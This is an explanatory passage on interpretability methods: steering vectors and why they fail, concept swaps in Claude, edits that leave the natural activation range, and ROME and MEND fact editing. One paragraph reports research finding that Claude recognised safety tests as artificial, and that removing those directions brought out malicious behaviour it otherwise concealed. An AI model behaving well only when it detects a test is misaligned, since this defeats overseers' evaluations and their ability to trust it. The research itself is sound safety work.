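Steering the larger Gemma 2 model with these features came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, and several forums matched it. Prompting still did better overall, and its score also improved, perhaps because the new labels were simpler. On the concept score alone, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed.

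Better labels were only part of the cause. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave the selected features their old labels back, they still steered better than randomly chosen features. A separate run with 100 random features and their old labels roughly reproduced the original low scores. The two studies are therefore compatible, since an average feature steers poorly but careful selection finds some that steer well. Dropping the requirement that features directly influence the output made only a modest difference. So for these features, unlike those in *AxBench*, being active on a topic predicted fairly well whether a feature would cause text about it.

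The scores depend on an automated judge, and Jørgensen and Hansen found several cases where it gave a concept score of 0 to text on the right topic. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model that is more useful for checking what a feature does than for deployment.

### Why some steering vectors are unreliable

Steering can backfire on some prompts even when it works on average. Braun studied this by applying CAA to Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes, such as its willingness to manipulate people. For each set, he built a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. He measured the effect on each question as the change in the logit difference between the answer that matched the behaviour and the one that did not.

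Steering moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of all test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. For the six least steerable behaviours it was about half, so steering did no better than chance at moving the model in the intended direction.

A lack of training data does not seem to be the explanation. For most behaviours, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The 150 pairs were among the 500, which raises this figure somewhat. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind was consistently better, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind tended to be hard with the others.

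Two geometric properties of the training activations did predict success. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between v and the difference for each pair. In the example with four activations, the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have a similarity of 3/5 = 0.6 with v = (3, 0). The average would be 1 if all the differences pointed in the same direction. Disagreement also shortens v, because the parts that disagree cancel. In the example, the differences have length 5 and v has length 3, a ratio of 1.67. In Braun's data this ratio was around 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable. Since the differences for each behaviour had similar lengths, these ratios imply average similarities of roughly 0.5 and less than 0.25.

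The other predictor is how well the activations with and without the behaviour separate along v:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(variance⁺ + variance⁻))

In the example, the readings along v are 4 and 5 with the behaviour and 1 and 2 without it. The means are 3 apart and both variances are 0.25, so d′ = 3/0.5 = 6. When the two groups overlap, one fixed shift moves some activations too far and others not far enough.

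Across the 36 behaviours, both measures correlated significantly with the size of the average effect and with the share of questions on which steering backfired. Braun concludes that CAA fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. He also projected the activations onto directions learned by two kinds of linear classifier, and the projections separated the groups almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because he fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each. With more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can usually separate two groups even if the labels are random.

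The predictors are correlations measured at one layer of one model. Some of the failures may also have a simpler cause. Tan and colleagues traced part of the unreliability to models' bias towards particular answers, such as "A" over "B", regardless of the question. But they also found that the same behaviours tended to be steerable in both Llama 2 and Qwen, which come from different developers. This suggests that the difficulty lies largely in the behaviours or the questions rather than in one particular model.

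### Swapping unspoken concepts in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used steering to study intermediate reasoning steps in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. They wanted directions for concepts that the model could put into words but might not have said.

To find directions for steering, researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final residual stream at the same position and at later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gave one matrix per layer, J. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J gives each token in the vocabulary a direction called a J-lens vector. The vector for "spider" is the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later.

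Their main edit exchanges two concepts. They express the relevant part of h as c_s units of the source vector v_s and c_t units of the target vector v_t, then swap the two amounts. This works out as

h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

so it is steering along v_t − v_s with a strength that depends on the input. If h contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the edit removes 2.5 units of "spider" and adds 2.5 of "ant".

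Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Swapping the intermediate concept from "spider" to "ant" changes the output to 6, although neither animal is named in the prompt. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. This supports the claim that changing the intermediate concept is enough to change the conclusion.

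The "ant" vector might contain some of the answer "6", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which would be surprising if the animal swap worked only by adding the answer.

A second objection is that J-lens vectors are bound to affect what the model says, because they are defined using their effect on outputs. So Gurnee and colleagues also built concept vectors from average activations, without the J-lens. They split each of these vectors into a part that a few J-lens vectors could express and a remainder, then swapped concepts along each part. They did this for the prompts with an unspoken step and for a simpler task in which Claude thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, and names it.

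| What they swapped | Target item among the top five answers | Predicted answer after an unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector that J-lens vectors express | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens amounts held at their normal values | 0% | 6% |

The part that J-lens vectors express made up only 6% to 7% of the concept vectors' variance in the naming task and 10% to 15% in the reasoning task, but it produced most of the effect. In the naming task, all the edits had the same length, so length cannot explain why this part had more effect than the rest of the concept vector. The rest is a more demanding control than random vectors because it also comes from the concept's own activations.

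A further experiment shows that a concept can be present without affecting every task. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while it processed the question. Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the J-lens output about equally often in every task. The swapped direction therefore controls what Claude reports and infers about the language, but Claude relies on something else to choose which language to continue in.

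Swapping countries, months, animals or numbers in simple questions produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present, partly because the formula makes a small edit when c_s is small. For numbers, Gurnee and colleagues also consider that the model may calculate without using these directions, or may represent numbers in a way that the vectors for number words do not match.

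Gurnee and colleagues applied the same tools to safety tests. In some tests, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that Claude had recognised the situation as artificial. They report that removing the directions for these words can bring out malicious behaviour that the model would otherwise have concealed. If so, its good behaviour in those tests depended partly on recognising them as tests. This claim of necessity also needs a control that removes unrelated directions of similar strength.

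## What a successful activation edit does and does not show

Patching, swapping and steering all give a network activations that its input did not produce, and sometimes activations that no input would produce. In the maximum network, copying only A from the run on (8, 2) into the run on (3, 5) gives A = 6 and B = 2. No input makes both positive, because A is positive only when x is larger and B only when y is. Both paths shut and the output is 0, although the larger of two unequal numbers from 0 to 100 is always at least 1.

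Copying A and B together also creates an impossible state, because C stays at 3 and D at 5, while A is normally positive only if C exceeds D. But this swap always gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The second layer's values are normal, since the ordinary input (3, 1) also produces E = 0 and F = 3. An impossible state therefore does not always invalidate an experiment, but researchers need some way to tell when it does.

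### How edits leave the natural distribution

The natural distribution is the range of activations that the unedited network produces on real inputs. Grant and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that copying coordinates between activations will eventually produce activations outside this range, unless the range has a very particular shape.

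Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. Rotating the coordinates first, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, doesn't help, because a disc has the same shape after any rotation.

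In general, a region is safe under every such swap only if it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. The natural values of A and B fail this condition, since each can be positive but never both at once. If a safe region also contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. For a region that fails the condition, the theorem guarantees only that at least one swap will leave it. It doesn't determine how many will or how far they will go.

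To see whether this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues tested three methods. In Llama 3 8B, they added the difference between two average activations, and separately replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. They also repeated the DAS experiment on Alpaca's price comparisons. They compared edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one set of points would have to move to match another. With all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than a second set of natural activations was. Even reconstructing an activation without changing any of its features moved it away from the natural ones. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid, because some departures from natural activations do no harm.

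### Harmless departures and hidden pathways

If W is the next weight matrix and Wv = 0, adding v to an activation h doesn't change W's output, because W(h + v) = Wh. More generally, a change to an activation doesn't undermine a claim about part of the network if that part gives the same output with and without the change. The change may still matter to a narrower claim. Adding v can change the individual products inside the matrix multiplication even though their sums stay the same, so an experimenter who studies single weights cannot ignore it.

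Another harmless case is a variable that affects later computation only through its sign. The switches in the maximum network work in much the same way, since all that matters is which of them is positive. A = 6 cannot occur naturally alongside C = 3 and D = 5, but it shuts off E just as a natural value would.

For the harmful case, Grant and colleagues built a small network that reads four numbers, h = (a, b, c, d), and has three units:

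U₁ = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

U₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5)

U₃ = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network assigns the input to the positive class if the units add up to more than 0, and to the negative class otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The steering vector is the average positive activation minus the average negative activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | U₁ | U₂ | U₃ | Total |
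|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Positive: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Negative: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering turns both negative activations positive, so it looks completely successful from the outputs. But steering works on (0, 0, 1, 0) only by switching on U₃, which is 0 for every natural activation. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The dormant direction in the dispute over DAS is another example.

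As a check, they move the steered activation to the nearest point on the line between the two positive activations. That point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the total is 0, so the effect disappears. They take this to confirm that the effect depended on leaving the natural distribution. However, that point is also the average of the two positive activations, and the network does not classify it as positive. The same correction cancels the effect on (0, 0, 1, 1), where steering worked through U₁, a unit that natural positive activations use. A point between natural activations can thus be unnatural itself, and moving an edit there can remove a genuine effect as well as a spurious one.

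Some departures from natural activations change nothing in the contexts a researcher tests but alter behaviour elsewhere. Grant and colleagues extend the example so that the positive class scores U₁ + U₂ + 0.5U₃, the negative class always scores 0.25, and a third class scores U₃ + c − 1, where c now comes from the context. After steering (0, 0, 1, 0), U₃ is 0.5. The positive and negative classes tie at 0.25, and the network breaks ties in favour of the positive class. With c = 0.5, the third class scores 0, so the positive class wins and the edit appears to work. With c = 0.9, the third class scores 0.4 and wins, although it would score −0.1 without the edit. No one can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their edits depart from natural activations and test the edits in varied contexts.

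### Keeping edits close to natural activations

One remedy is to penalise departures while searching for the directions to swap. For each swap, Grant and colleagues find natural activations that already have the values the edited activation should have, and average them to get a target h*. They then add a penalty to the DAS training loss:

penalty = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

where ĥ is the edited activation and cos is the cosine similarity. On Alpaca's price task, a small weight on this penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

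They also tested a version that penalises departures only along the directions that carry the variables. The data were artificial activations from ten classes, with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. The earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions was 0.032 after training on outputs alone and 0.007 after training on the penalty alone, and IIA was above 99% in both cases. But the penalty gave better results when they trained the alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, a larger departure during training predicted lower IIA on the new classes, and the size of the departure accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA. These runs used different losses, though, so something else about the losses could explain part of the relationship.

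The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and even a small departure can activate a hidden pathway. The penalty also requires natural examples with the right combination of values. For the swap from (8, 2) into (3, 5), the target would be the activation for an input where x = 3, y = 5 and "x exceeds y" is true, but no such input exists.

Steering has a related problem when a concept's values lie along a curve. Suppose a model stores the days of the week at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. A straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.23 of the centre, where no day is much closer than the others. The shorter path around the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

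Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and replaced the model's activation with each of 50 successive points along the curve. For comparison, they did the same along a straight line between the same endpoints.

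Along the curve, probability moved steadily from one day to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities. They then measured how far each edited output p was from the nearest point q on that curve:

distance = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

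This is 0 if p and q are identical. The second and third columns of the table give the distance accumulated along the path.

| Task | Output distance, straight line | Output distance, curve | Match to the activation curve, straight line | Match to the activation curve, path found from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
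| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

On average, steering along the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to natural ones. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the curve from Monday to Thursday runs through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. The last two columns come from the reverse test, in which Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path through natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The match is an R², where 1 means the path of activations they found coincides with the activation curve. These paths were closer to the curve than straight lines were, although the match for ages was only moderate. This is stronger evidence that the curve matters to the model's behavior, even though they searched within a subspace derived from the same activations.

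The method also worked on surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues gave a model random walks over words arranged in a 5 × 5 grid. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the predicted row but left the column nearly unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. In a network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly, while steering in a straight line produced blurred cars and then a sudden jump. All these concepts have ordered values with plenty of examples of each. It is less clear what curve a researcher should fit for a behaviour such as refusal.

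### When many directions have the same effect

Even an edit that stays close to natural activations may not identify the direction that the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no steering vector can be recovered uniquely from its effect on the output. For a small edit, the change in the logits is approximately

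change ≈ αJv

where v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives each logit's response to a small change in each entry of the activation. If some other vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. So does v plus any multiple of v₀, which gives infinitely many candidates.

For example, suppose an output equals h₁ − h₂. Adding (1, 0), (2, 1) or (5, 4) to (h₁, h₂) raises the output by 1, because equal changes to both coordinates cancel.

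The algebra is sound, but it assumes that v₀ exists. Language models have far more logits than activation dimensions, so J need not map any direction to zero. J also varies between prompts, and v₀ would have to satisfy the equation for all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath support the assumption by showing that activations vary appreciably along only a small fraction of their dimensions. But the directions along which activations barely vary may not be the ones that have no effect on the output. In the three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues used to criticize DAS, h₂ is always 0, yet the output depends on it more strongly than on any other unit. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the two sets of directions coincide.

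They also tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. Adding a random vector at right angles to v barely changed how strongly classifiers detected the trait. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and they treated differences below 0.2 as negligible.

The differences in the logits are much larger. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random vector of the same length as v. In Qwen, this moved the logits 85% to 105% as much as steering had, depending on the trait, and in Llama, 54% to 84% as much. The random vectors clearly affected the models' later layers, even though the trait scores hardly changed.

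Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the logits differently. They divide the distance between the outputs for v and v + v₀ by the distance between the outputs for v and an unrelated random vector of the same length. The ratio was below 1 for every trait, which they take as a sign of equivalence. However, the random vector is roughly at right angles to v, so it is about √2 times as far from v as v + v₀ is. The ratio would therefore be about 0.71 even if the logits responded equally to every direction, and in Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's ratios, from 0.47 to 0.68, are somewhat better evidence that some directions matter less.

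Another test compared v with a vector from a different method, the direction along which the activations varied most. In one case the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, but the sentiment scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This might mean both vectors had a similar effect, or that neither changed sentiment by much.

These experiments show that scores for broad traits cannot distinguish between many different edits, but not that the edits are equivalent inside the model. Although Venkatesh and Kurapath let the researcher access the activations, their definition of equivalence depends only on the final output. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a broader standard, under which researchers have identified a representation once they can locate it, reproduce its pattern of activation and intervene on it with stable effects. This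 standard uses evidence from probes and later activations as well as behaviour.

Under that standard, researchers can distinguish many of the candidates. Suppose again that the output equals h₁ − h₂, and that natural activations with and without a concept differ by (1, 0). The vector (1, 0) matches this difference, but (2, 1) and (5, 4) do not. If an intermediate layer uses the component along (1, 1) and a later layer cancels its effect, the candidates also produce different intermediate computations, which researchers can record and ablate.

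The argument still holds for a direction that affects no later component. The model computes the same thing whether or not a steering vector includes that direction, so only its correlation with the concept could justify including it. Makelov and colleagues disagreed with the developers of DAS about the same question, whether including such a direction is justified.

### Editing a value that the model goes on to use

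Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, use a different kind of evidence. If an edit changes a stored value, the model should use the new value in its next step, and the result should depend on what that step is. If the edit only pushes the model towards a particular answer, the model should give that answer whatever the next step is.

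They tested this with a task in which a language model reads a starting state and a list of moves, then writes the state after each move. The task has eight states and two versions of the rules, which come from the mathematical groups Q₈ and D₈. In Q₈, the states are 1, i, j, k and their negatives, and each move multiplies the current state by i, j or one of their negatives. Order matters, because i·j = k but j·i = −k. The visible part of each state records whether it is 1, i, j or k, and a hidden bit records the sign. The order of the moves doesn't affect the visible part, but the model has to follow it to get the hidden bit right.

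Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write these states. At layer 12, at the token for the current hidden bit, they then made the edit

h′ = h + P(μ(new state) − μ(current state))

where μ is the average activation for a state and P projects onto a subspace of 16 dimensions. The edit flips the hidden bit inside the model but leaves the written token as it was.

Suppose the text shows the state as k, and the edit changes the state inside the model to −k. If the next move is to multiply by i, the original state gives i·k = −j and the edited state gives i·(−k) = j, so the hidden bit the model writes next shows which state it used.

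The model followed the edited state in 80% of cases in Q₈ and 91% in D₈. When the edit was made in an equally large subspace chosen at random, or in one at right angles to the original subspace, the model followed it in about 2% of cases. These control rates are far below 50% because Shih and colleagues counted only cases where the original and edited states lead to different bits, so a model unaffected by the edit produces the original state's bit. Replacing the entire activation with the new state's average worked no better than the 16-dimensional edit.

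Two further controls test whether the edit supplies a state or just the next answer. In one, the move-swap control, the edited state stays the same while the next move changes. From −k, multiplying by i gives j, but multiplying by j gives −i, so the hidden bit should differ. The model's answers matched the move it received more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points in Q₈ and 68 in D₈.

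In the second control, Shih and colleagues copied in an activation from a real run that had reached the new state, but whose next move led to the opposite bit from the one now required. If the activation carried that next answer along with the state, the model should have repeated it. Instead, the model gave the bit required by the current move in 80% of cases in Q₈ and 90% in D₈. This control also shows that one natural activation works about as well as an average.

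Shih and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. The model followed the edited state in 93% of cases in Q₈ and 94% in D₈, and it passed both controls by wide margins.

Only training on the written steps produced a model that used the hidden bit. The edit left the original model at chance, along with a version trained on the same moves and final states without writing the steps in between. A probe would have missed this difference, because the edited token itself states the bit, so the bit can be read there with perfect accuracy in every version of the model.

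When the model wrote its own steps, the edit still changed the next state in 90% of cases in D₈, and the final answer followed the edited state in 85%. In Q₈ the figures were 66% and 72%. The 66% fell short of the 70% threshold Shih and colleagues had set in advance. They included only runs in which the model had made no mistakes before the edit, which excluded more than half of the Q₈ runs.

A model can store a variable in a few dimensions but update it through several attention connections. Editing one dimension was enough for the full effect in Q₈, and editing two was enough in D₈. In Q₈, blocking a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the model's preference for the edited state. In D₈, blocking any single connection removed at most 24%, and blocking four together removed 69%.

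### Function vectors and natural activations

Shih and colleagues then asked whether function vectors, which can make a model perform a task without examples, work in the same way. In the Q₈ model, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But the function vector's edit was 2.19 times as large, had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with the direct edit, and lay mostly outside the 16-dimensional subspace. Its success therefore does not show that it changes the same stored value as the direct edit, although these measurements do not exclude the possibility that later layers convert it into that value.

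For ordinary language tasks, nobody knows what internal state the model should have or how the model should update that state. Shih and colleagues therefore compared the function vector with the model's own activations on two tasks, changing verbs from present to past in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt had ten examples and a question. A correct prompt paired each word with its right answer, such as "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", while a shuffled prompt mixed up the pairs so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task.

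All the edits started from the shuffled prompt. For the reference edit, Shih and colleagues replaced the activation at the final token with its value from the correct prompt, at one chosen layer and every later one. This produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts. They scored the other edits by how much each increased the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, as a share of the reference edit's increase.

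| Edit at the final token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation at the chosen layer and all later ones (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| Correct activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, scaled up to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
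| Function vector for the other task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural change is the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. The effective function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size they had almost no effect, and copying in the correct activation at one layer also had almost none. The vectors therefore did not work by restoring the activation the model normally has at that point.

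One possible reason is where the edits took place. Shih and colleagues added the vectors at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but built them from attention heads several layers later. If the model has not yet worked out the task at the final token by layer 7 or 8, a correct activation from that layer could not help much. In addition, the earlier tokens still came from the shuffled prompt. The results leave open whether the model has a natural task state at another layer or position, or spread over several.

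In Llama, the function vector for Spanish worked much better than any of the comparison vectors, so its direction mattered. In Qwen, the function vector for another task worked at least as well as the one for past tense. Without that control, researchers could easily have mistaken the effect in Qwen for evidence of a direction specific to past tense.

Shih and colleagues tested whether the model turns the added vector into a lasting state of its own by adding it at the usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. In all 14 cases, across four tasks, the subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless it came late in the network, so the model seems to depend on the vector's continued presence. They also assigned the right and wrong answers to arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. The unedited models usually followed the new assignment, but the effect of steering did not, so the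 vector was not a general signal for "the correct answer".

Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in Claude comes closer to the state-tracking result, because the same edit had different and appropriate effects on different questions.

The comparison with function vectors covers one task and one layer in each of two models, and Shih and colleagues chose these settings because steering worked well there. The differences between Qwen and Llama could come from the task, the layer or the strength rather than the model. The state-tracking experiment used models trained to write down the variable that the edit changes. It is still unknown how often ordinary steering changes a value that the model goes on to use.

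## Rewriting a single fact in the weights

Researchers change what a model recalls on every later prompt by editing its weights, usually those of an MLP. The best-known methods calculate the new weights from a hypothesis about how an MLP stores facts.

### An MLP as a memory

Let k be the vector of an MLP's neuron activations and W the matrix that maps them to the MLP's output, Wk. On the key-value view, this multiplication works like a lookup, in which the key k identifies the subject and the value Wk encodes information about that subject.

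*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) applies this idea to single neurons. The paper conjectures that a neuron's input weights match a pattern in the text and its output weights raise the probability of the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the whole vector k as one key and the whole output as one value. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the key is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", and the value includes the information that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

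A single matrix can store several pairs. If k₁ and k₂ have length 1 and are at right angles, then W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ recalls both values exactly, because Wk₁ = v₁(k₁ᵀk₁) + v₂(k₂ᵀk₁) = v₁, and the same holds for k₂. If the keys overlap, this W mixes some of v₂ into what it recalls for k₁. With more keys than dimensions, some keys must overlap, and the best available W minimizes the total squared error.

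### Deriving the ROME update

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced, changes the value for one key while disturbing the others as little as possible. They apply it to a middle-layer MLP, chosen using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. If the columns of K are the stored keys and the columns of V are their values, the problem is to find the matrix W′ that

minimises ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v

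where k is the subject's key and v is the new value. The solution takes four steps:

1. Assume that the original W was already the least-squares solution for the stored pairs, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.
2. Add the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a vector Λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ.
3. Subtract the first equation from the second and write C for KKᵀ. This gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.
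4. Choose Λ so that W′k = v, which requires Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The result is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

This is a rank-one edit. It reads the input along C⁻¹k and writes along v − Wk, the difference between the new value and the old one. For any other key q, the output changes by

(v − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The fraction is the share of the edit that q receives. It is 1 when q equals k and 0 when q is at right angles to C⁻¹k.

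The formula holds even if training did not make W the least-squares solution. If V is defined as the current outputs WK, the equation in step 1 is always true, and ROME makes the smallest total squared change to those outputs.

C is the second-moment matrix of the keys, which records the directions they lie along and how strongly. Nobody has a list of everything a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys, taken from every token in a sample of Wikipedia articles.

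### Finding the key and the value

To find k, ROME runs the model on several short random texts that each end with the subject's name, and averages the neuron activations at the name's last token. The average is meant to represent the subject in any context. Using the name alone lowered ROME's overall score from 89.2 to 86.1 on the paper's benchmark.

To find v, they replace the MLP's output at that token with an adjustable vector z and use gradient descent to minimise

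average of −log P(new answer) + KL divergence on "[subject] is a"

The first term makes the model give the new answer to the factual prompt. The second discourages changes in how the model categorizes the subject. No weights change during this search, so the new value is a trained activation edit, which the ROME formula then writes into the weights. The procedure took about two seconds per fact on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

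### A two-dimensional edit

Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The old value is Wk = (1, 0), so v − Wk = (−1, 1). C⁻¹k is (1, 0), and the denominator is 1. The update adds −1 and 1 to the first column of W, so the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The edit sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended, and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. But the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with k, so it receives 60% of the edit, and its output moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4).

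C can reduce this damage. Suppose the memory contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. Then C has rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), and C⁻¹k = (0.676, −0.432), which is nearly perpendicular to the common key (0.6, 0.8).

| Key | Output before | After, with C the identity | After, with (0.6, 0.8) nine times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
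| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |

The output for the common key now changes by only 9% of the edit, but the output for the rare key (0, 1) changes a lot. If the common key is counted nine times, the total squared change to these two outputs falls from 6.5 to 1.0. ROME therefore protects keys in proportion to how often they appear in the sample, and it can still damage the output for an unusual key.

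### Editors that learn the update

Ordinary fine-tuning also produces rank-one changes, because for a single input k to a matrix W, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is δkᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to the output Wk. If C is the identity, ROME's update is the same as one gradient step on the squared error ½‖v − Wk‖², with a step size of 1/‖k‖².

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) introduced MEND, which uses this structure differently. MEND trains small auxiliary networks that take k and δ from the fine-tuning gradient and return a modified pair, which it uses to build the weight change. The networks are trained on example edits to make changes that work for rephrased prompts and don't affect unrelated answers. This training takes hours or days, but each edit then takes about a tenth of a second, according to Meng and colleagues.

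MEND doesn't need a theory of how an MLP stores facts, so its success shows that a small weight change can produce the new answer but doesn't test the key-value view. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that MEND's edits get worse as the model moves away from the weights MEND was trained with, until it can no longer edit at all. MALMEN, a later editor that also learns its updates, can change thousands of facts at once.

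### Efficacy, generalization and locality

Researchers usually judge fact edits by three measures. Efficacy is the share of edits that succeed on the prompt used to make them. Generalization is the share that succeed on paraphrases of that prompt. Locality, also called specificity, is the share of prompts about other subjects for which the model still gives the right answer.

Whether a locality test detects damage depends on which other subjects it includes. Meng and colleagues first used zsRE, a question-answering benchmark that tests locality on randomly chosen facts. Every editor scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on these facts, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model, so the test could hardly detect any damage. In the two-dimensional example, testing only (0, 1) after the first edit would be equally uninformative.

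In 2022, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to write into a model, and used it to test several editors on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 separate edits. An edit counts as effective if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. Locality requires the true answer to remain more probable for neighbouring facts. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to another city, for example, the locality prompts cover other places in Paris, such as the Louvre. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these two measures and a third, which repeats the effectiveness test on paraphrased prompts.

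| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
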